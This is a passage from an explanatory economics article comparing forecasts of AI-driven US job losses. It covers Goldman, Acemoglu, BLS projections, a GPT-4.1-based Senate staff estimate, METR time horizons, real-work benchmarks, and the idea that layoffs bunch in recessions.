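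The net figure also depends on hiring outside office work. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that it fell from 16,000 to 11,000 mainly because companies were hiring builders and electricians for data centres. It also reports that by December 2026 Goldman put construction employment linked to data centres 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, so the net loss could then rise again even if AI replaced no more office workers than before.

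The 125,000 is also an average, so job losses could start lower and rise. If they started from zero and grew by the same amount every month, they would reach 25,000 a month after one year, 125,000 after five and 250,000 after ten. Peng's 25,000 would match that path if the ten years began in about autumn 2024. If they began when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, losses should have averaged more than 70,000 a month over the year she studied, well above her figure.

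If job losses start slowly, they also have to be faster later for the forecast to hold. Suppose the ten years began in January 2026 and displacement stays at 25,000 workers a month until the end of 2027, in line with Goldman's expectation of another quiet year. Only 600,000 workers would have lost their jobs by then, so the other 14.4 million would have to lose theirs over the next eight years, at 150,000 a month.

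Either rate would be modest next to ordinary turnover. Briggs points out that the United States creates about 30 million jobs a year and loses about 29 million. Displacing 15 million workers over ten years would add 1.5 million losses a year, about 5% more than usual, so creating jobs 5% faster would offset them. The extra losses would average 125,000 a month, which would have raised the 1.6 million layoffs in September 2026 by 8%.

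The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, similarly projects that 6 million to 16 million US workers may need to change occupation by 2035, an average of 50,000 to 133,000 a month over ten years. A customer service agent who loses her job and finds the same work at another company is displaced by Goldman's definition but hasn't changed occupation, so McKinsey's figures would normally be lower for the same amount of disruption.

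Briggs and Acemoglu disagree mainly about whether job creation will speed up by 5%. Briggs points to the past 80 years, when new kinds of work accounted for about 85% of job growth. Acemoglu replies that no economic law makes job creation match job destruction. Since the late 1970s, he says, the economy has mostly failed to create enough work for people without a college degree, and the share of men without degrees who have a job has fallen considerably.

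### Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks

In 2024 Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that AI would affect only 4.6% of tasks within ten years. He started with the share of work exposed to AI, about 20%, and multiplied it by the share of exposed work that firms would find cheap enough to automate, 23%:

20% × 23% = 4.6%

The 23% came from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, by Maja Svanberg, Neil Thompson and others. They compared the cost of a vision system with the wages of people whose tasks it could do, and found that automation would be cost-effective for tasks that account for 23% of those wages. Acemoglu applied that share to all exposed tasks, including the writing and analysis that language models do.

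The estimate of how much AI changes within the decade depends most on the cost-effective share. If firms found every exposed task worth automating, the estimate would rise from 4.6% to 20%.

The price of using AI has fallen quickly enough to put the 23% in doubt. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* lists an earlier finding that the price of equally good models fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Estimates vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of about 3-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 24-fold on another, and other estimates of up to 1,000-fold.

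If model prices fall 13-fold a year, an AI system that costs ten times as much as the worker becomes cheaper after about 11 months, and one that costs 100 times as much does so in under two years. Even if prices fall only 3-fold a year, the two systems become cheaper after about two and four years. If the price of the model were the only cost, a figure of 23% would be out of date long before the ten years were up.

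Firms also have to pay to connect and maintain an AI system. Suppose an insurer spends $50,000 a year on staff who check claim forms. An AI system would cost $80,000 a year, made up of $20,000 for the model and $60,000 to connect it to the insurer's records and maintain it. If the model's price falls 13-fold, the system still costs about $61,500, so the insurer keeps its staff, as it would even if the model were free. An insurer with ten times as many forms would spend $500,000 on staff, while the system would cost $260,000 even at the model's original price.

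Thompson makes a similar argument on the Goldman podcast. A system that gives medical advice, for example, needs access to private records, and one that has to be extremely accurate can be expensive to run. He expects large businesses to automate before small ones, and some tasks to take a very long time to change, if they change at all.

The other costs can also fall. Part of the insurer's $60,000 pays for software work, which AI is making cheaper, and a company that sells the same system to hundreds of insurers can spread the cost. Acemoglu said in June 2026 that, except in software engineering, employers still lacked reliable, easy-to-use applications. Cheaper models therefore make 4.6% look too low for a ten-year estimate, but there is no better number because nobody has measured how fast the cost of a complete system is falling.

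In a newer forecast, Acemoglu expects net job losses of less than 2% to 4% within five years, and larger losses over 10 to 15 years if companies continue to build AI mainly to replace people. In a workforce of 167 million, the five-year limits equal 3.3 million to 6.7 million jobs, or about 55,000 to 110,000 a month. Those are upper limits, but they already subtract new jobs, and Goldman expects no net loss in the long run. Acemoglu is more pessimistic than Goldman about total employment, even though he expects AI to do less.

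### The government's projections for 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes its ten-year projections by estimating first the size of the labour force, then the whole economy, then output and employment in each industry, and finally employment in each occupation. The latest projections show total employment rising from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, an increase of 3.5%, compared with 10.9% over the previous decade.

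These projections could not show AI causing mass unemployment, because the Bureau assumes full employment in the final year. If they show fewer people working in one occupation, they must show more working in others. The Bureau also assumes that technology and productivity will advance much as they have in the past. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the Bureau's method would project more output and the same number of jobs. If AI helped some industries more than others, jobs would move between them, but the Bureau has no data for estimating those shifts. It warns that if technology advances much faster than before, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

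The Bureau of Labor Statistics changes a projection to account for AI only when its staff find convincing evidence. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, most of these changes were in computing, the arts and media, law, and office, sales and business work.

The table gives projections for the four fields from three successive rounds, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), so small differences between rows mean little.

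| Field | Occupation or group | Decade | Projected change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software developers | 2024–34 | +15.8% |
| Software | All computing and mathematical occupations | 2025–35 | +7.3% |
| Customer service | Customer service representatives | 2025–35 | −5% |
| Law | Lawyers | 2023–33 | +5.2% |
| Law | Paralegals | 2024–34 | +0.2% |
| Law | Legal secretaries | 2024–34 | −5.8% |
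| Medicine | All healthcare practitioners | 2025–35 | +8.0% |
| Medicine | Nurse practitioners | 2025–35 | +41.0% |
| Medicine | Medical transcriptionists | 2024–34 | −4.9% |

Between the 2023–33 round and the one a year later, the Bureau lowered its growth projection for software developers from 17.9% to 15.8% and for paralegals from 1.2% to 0.2%. Its projection for customer service representatives changed little, from −5.5% to −5%.

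The largest projected losses are in occupations that computers have long been shrinking. TechInformed reported that by 2035 employment is projected to fall 34% for word processors and typists, nearly 28% for telephone operators and 26% for data entry keyers. The Bureau attributes these declines to several technologies, including AI, automated phone systems and software that reads printed text.

The Bureau projects only slightly slower growth for occupations with more observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory found that projected growth falls by 0.6 percentage points for every 10 points of exposure. At that rate, an occupation whose workers had handed every task to AI would be projected to grow only 6 points less over ten years than one with no exposure. Goldman's 25 hard-hit occupations lost four times as much in five years. The Bureau evidently expects high exposure to change most occupations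 without eliminating many jobs.

Massenkoff found that the Bureau's earlier projections usually had the right direction but added little to a simple extension of past growth. For medical transcriptionists, continuing the trend since 2010 would remove about 40% of the remaining jobs by 2034, but the Bureau projects a loss of 4.9%. Extending past trends can't predict a sudden change in direction, such as a fast transition to AI, and the Bureau's method wouldn't show that transition in advance either.

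### Asking ChatGPT about the next ten years

In October 2025 the Democratic staff of the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions forecast in *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* that AI and automation could replace 97 million US jobs in ten years. Bernie Sanders, the committee's senior minority member, had asked them to study what he calls "artificial labor". The number comes from ratings by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

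The staff had the model sort 15,638 O*NET tasks from 774 occupations into four categories: tasks that technology could not automate, could automate with a person involved, could partly automate or could fully automate "in the next 10 years". They combined these ratings into a score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. They then converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied it by the occupation's 2023 employment and added up the results.

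The question covered robots and other machines as well as language models, which is why the largest losses include those for fast-food workers (89%) and warehouse and freight labourers (81%). Goldman's forecast covers a much narrower technology, so the two totals are not directly comparable. Ninety-seven million jobs over ten years is about 808,000 a month, more than six times Goldman's average.

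The method estimates job losses directly from what a machine could do. It does not account for the price of the machines, how quickly employers buy them, whether cheaper services attract more customers, or whether a worker could keep a job after machines take over half its tasks. The staff adapted the method from Eloundou and colleagues, who had not used it to predict job losses.

For occupations in three of the four fields, the results are hard to reconcile with other evidence:

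- **Customer service representatives** would lose 83% of their jobs. That requires a fall of about 16% a year, more than three times the fall in the year to May 2025.
- **Software developers** would lose 54%, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of 15.8% over nearly the same decade.
- **Registered nurses** would lose 40%, although the Bureau expects the number of healthcare practitioners to grow by 8%.

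The Bureau's projections assume that technology advances at its usual pace, so they can't disprove the staff's forecast. But the ratings are the weaker evidence. Mouchel and colleagues' re-rating showed that changing the evidence and instructions a model receives can move such a total by tens of millions of workers.

GPT-4.1 also had no information about the next ten years. Its training text includes many earlier forecasts, including the 2013 one with its "decade or two", and its answers may partly repeat them. The staff acknowledged that nobody knows what will happen, and called their result one possible future in which companies automate aggressively.

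The ten-year time frame appears only in the wording of the question to GPT-4.1. If the staff had asked about five years, the same steps would have produced a five-year forecast, which would have been smaller only if GPT-4.1 had rated the tasks differently.

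## The case for a shorter or longer transition

Goldman's economists, Acemoglu and the Bureau of Labor Statistics all assumed a period of about ten years, which critics can argue is too short or too long. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, reduces the dispute to when AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strongly the economy creates new jobs. It counts Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among "the alarmed", who expect reliable AI within five to ten years and doubt that enough new jobs will follow. It puts Acemoglu and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor among "the patient".

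### Amodei's one to five years

In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, a period that ends in May 2030.

Amodei's unemployment forecast requires far more than the loss of entry-level jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations made up about 4% of the Stanford payroll sample, so halving their number would remove about 2% of all jobs. If entry-level white-collar work employs twice as many people, the loss is 4%. Raising unemployment from, say, 4.5% to 10% would put another 9.2 million people out of work. If each of them needed a year to find a new job, AI would have to displace about 765,000 workers a month, six times Goldman's average. The forecast therefore depends on AI replacing experienced workers too, and on new jobs appearing slowly.

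There is little evidence for either so far. At its recent pace, the payroll shortfall among young Americans in exposed jobs would grow from 19% to about 36% by May 2030, and AI may have caused only part of it. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous" (The News International, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics*), but Amodei's forecast was about half of entry-level white-collar jobs, which is far fewer.

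By May 2026, Lichtenberg reports, Amodei was citing the Jevons paradox to argue that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone can stay employed doing the other 10%. By the formula used earlier for paralegals, the total amount of work would have to grow tenfold to keep the same number of people employed.

A month later Amodei was gloomier. In a policy essay summarised by ifeng's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), he called large and lasting job losses quite likely, even if governments try to soften them, and said they might be inherent in a technology that copies so much of human thinking. He proposed insurance for workers forced into lower-paid jobs, tax breaks for employers that keep staff, and a basic income if demand for human labour falls permanently. The essay dwelt more on these remedies than on the prospect of mass unemployment. In November, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns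 AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) described his warning as applying to "some" entry-level white-collar jobs.

### METR's time horizons

The main evidence for a fast transition is how quickly AI is improving, and the best-known measure of that is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. Agents tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to each model's results:

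p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Those two figures alone imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, but they come from different sets of tasks. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, then in about September 2027 AI would have even odds of completing a task that takes a person a working month,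 and in autumn 2028 one that takes a working year.

The trend in METR's time horizons has held up better than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the newest estimate, that gives a range of 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the projected dates by only about four months.

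*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician William Fithian (2026), found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Part of the early growth in horizons was therefore easy to achieve. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, so this doesn't affect the recent doublings.

The larger uncertainty is how much time horizons tell us about jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. The horizons are based on how long tasks take people new to a project, such as freelancers, who are slower than someone who already knows it. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals.

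Employers also need a model to succeed more than half the time. If k were 0.86, a model with a 50% chance of success on 27-hour tasks would have at least an 80% chance only on tasks of about five and a half hours or less.

AI does worse where judgement matters. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when nobody can quickly check the answers.

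Records from inside AI companies give much shorter horizons than benchmarks do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark projections with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. For the best models in September 2026, the projections gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. OpenAI's internal estimate was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter. When the estimates covered the same models, the gap was still 33-fold. Critics replied that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic may be further ahead. Naam points out that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

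### Why two tests of real work disagreed

Two tests from late 2025 were designed to measure how well AI does the kind of work people are paid for. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, software developers, nurses and customer service representatives. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work and produced an example answer for each. Other professionals then compared that answer with the AI's without knowing which was which.

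The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI produces | A document, spreadsheet or similar file | Everything the client ordered |
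| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| What counts as success | At least as good as the professional's version | Good enough for the client to accept |
| Best first score | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

GDPval gave the AI the files and instructions it needed, and most of the tasks were office work that language models handle well. Many of the freelance projects needed specialist design software and several finished files that fit together. The agents often delivered unusable files, left parts out or produced work that looked amateurish.

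An AI can do fairly well on each part of a project and still rarely complete the whole project. If a project had five parts and an AI got each one right 47.6% of the time, it would get all five right only 2.4% of the time. The match with the Remote Labor Index score is a coincidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 83% on GDPval in March 2026. An AI that got each part right 83% of the time would complete 39% of five-part projects, so success on whole projects could rise suddenly after years near zero.

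The 2.5% figure is for agents from October 2025, which are far weaker than today's. But a newer test suggests that whole assignments remain hard. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

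The transition will be short only if AI can manage whole assignments or firms split their work into pieces that AI can handle. The GDPval scores are good evidence that AI can do the pieces, but splitting up the work takes people and time.

### Automating AI research first

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI to clear these obstacles soon because it will speed up its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean a system so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

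Its main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

Five simple extrapolations of current trends put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The group's full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold speedup, gives a median arrival date of February 2027.

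The forecast is sensitive to METR's estimate of the total speedup, which is uncertain. METR said that anything from 1.3-fold to threefold would not surprise it. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a multiplicative scale, a twofold total speedup implies an AI-driven speedup of 2^0.8, or about 1.7-fold, while a 1.3-fold total implies about 1.2-fold. Outsiders can't easily check which is closer, because METR had to remove much of its evidence from the published report at Anthropic's request.

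OpenAI's plans are only slightly slower. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models.

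Forecasts like these can change within months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one member's median date for automating software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a METR time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast seemed much too low by March, because a new model had reached about 12 hours. The latest reading of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although METR has changed its tasks since then.

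The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast is about what AI will be able to do. Even if it is right, employers would still have to buy the systems, connect them to their records and decide which workers to keep. Rapid job losses would therefore also require existing firms to adopt AI far faster than they adopted earlier technologies, or new firms built around AI to take their customers.

### AI as a normal technology

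Narayanan and Kapoor make the case for a longer transition in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and reorganising work around those products. Breakthroughs can happen quickly, but organisations change slowly because people, contracts and laws do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades.

The leading example in the case for a longer transition is the electric factory. Early owners replaced the central steam engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came almost 40 years later, once factories had put a motor on each machine, arranged the machines in the order of production and trained workers for the new layout. An insurer that gives its claims staff a chatbot is at the same stage as those early owners.

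The argument depends on people continuing to reorganise work, which Brookings describes as a slow and costly move from isolated pilots to large-scale use. So far, only a quarter of US businesses report using AI.

Unlike an electric motor, however, AI can do some of the work of reorganising. A coding agent can connect a model to an insurer's old claims system, a job that used to need a team of programmers. If a shortage of software holds firms back, AI could shorten the delay. It would help less where a firm is waiting for a decision from a regulator or manager.

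Narayanan also expects the supervision and checking around each task to grow as the task itself shrinks. Lichtenberg reports that the political writer Richard Hanania adds that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as having someone to share the blame. That could delay layoffs for years in a comfortable company, but it does little to protect workers at an outsourcing firm whose client can cancel the contract.

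### Erdil's 2040 and surveys of expectations

Ege Erdil, a researcher often cited as a forecaster with long timelines, expected in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would take about 30 years to be able to do every task that people do remotely. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, AI had made slow progress on acting independently, common sense and routine physical work, which Erdil thought were harder than specialised skills such as mathematics or coding. Advances in coding and mathematics would therefore be poor guides to the rest of the economy. AI's weak results on METR's judgement tasks and on Epoch's real work support that view.

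In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil's expected wait has therefore roughly halved in under two years, or fallen by more than half if "full automation" includes physical work.

Goldman estimates that AI could automate 25% of work hours and forecasts that this will raise productivity by 15% over ten years. Erdil's date of 2040 is more than ten years away, but an economy on course to automate everything by then would probably reach that 15% gain years earlier than Goldman expects. Erdil also gives a 20% chance that AI will improve fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029.

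FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks 15 forecasts from researchers, company leaders and the prediction site Metaculus. In April 2026 the median forecasts fell between 2026 and 2046. People who publish precise dates for full automation are an unusual group, so the forecasts are better evidence of how much they disagree than of what experts in general think.

Executives expect much smaller changes. In the survey for *Firm Data on AI*, executives in four countries predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while workers expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. At the executives' pace, the loss would be about 1.2% after five years, less than the 2–4% that Acemoglu gives as an upper limit. Executives know their own hiring plans, but US businesses have recently underestimated how soon they would adopt AI, so executives may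 be underestimating its effects too.

### Layoffs that wait for a recession

In October 2026 Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that automation has historically cut jobs in bursts, whereas in all these arguments the transition is a steady process that is either fast or slow. Lichtenberg reports that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, held steady during expansions but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards.

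One explanation is that firms can postpone an unpleasant reorganisation while sales are growing. When sales fall, they have to reduce costs anyway, and they cut the jobs that machines can already do.

Goldman's 25 hard-hit occupations lost an average of 25% of their jobs in five years, and about another 4% for each extra percentage point on the national unemployment rate. If a recession raised unemployment by three points, they would lose about 37% in five years, or 8.8% a year instead of 5.6%. Across industries, each 1% productivity gain from technology usually raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and by a further 0.1 to 0.2 points when unemployment was already rising.

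This changes what a ten-year forecast implies for workers. The table uses Goldman's estimate of 15 million displaced workers and assumes, for illustration, that 60% of them lose their jobs in a two-year recession. As before, it assumes each displaced worker takes a year to find another job.

| | Workers displaced per month | Out of work at once | Added to the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
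| Even pace for ten years | 125,000 | 1.5 million | 0.9 points |
| Eight calm years | 62,500 | 0.75 million | 0.4 points |
| Two recession years | 375,000 | 4.5 million | 2.7 points |

The total is the same, but AI would add three times as much to unemployment in the recession as on the smooth path. That is on top of the jobs the recession would destroy without AI, and new jobs would be harder to find. Briggs warns that AI could amplify the business cycle in this way.

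Low job losses today are weak evidence for either a slow transition or a coming burst of losses, because they would appear in both cases. Goldman's argument assumes that firms will treat AI as they treated earlier office and factory machines, and it draws on only four episodes, one caused by a pandemic. The routine jobs lost in 2008 might have disappeared because demand for houses and cars fell, with machines only preventing their return.

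AI could also reduce employment without a recession if employers hire fewer people. 赵 reports early signs of pressure on employment in Goldman's data. Service industries that use more AI now have higher unemployment, and the link is statistically significant. Their employment has also grown slightly more slowly, but that difference could be due to chance.

Goldman expects the US economy to grow by 2.4% in 2027 and doesn't forecast a recession. If that is right, employers may go another year without a downturn, which is when they have historically automated the most jobs.
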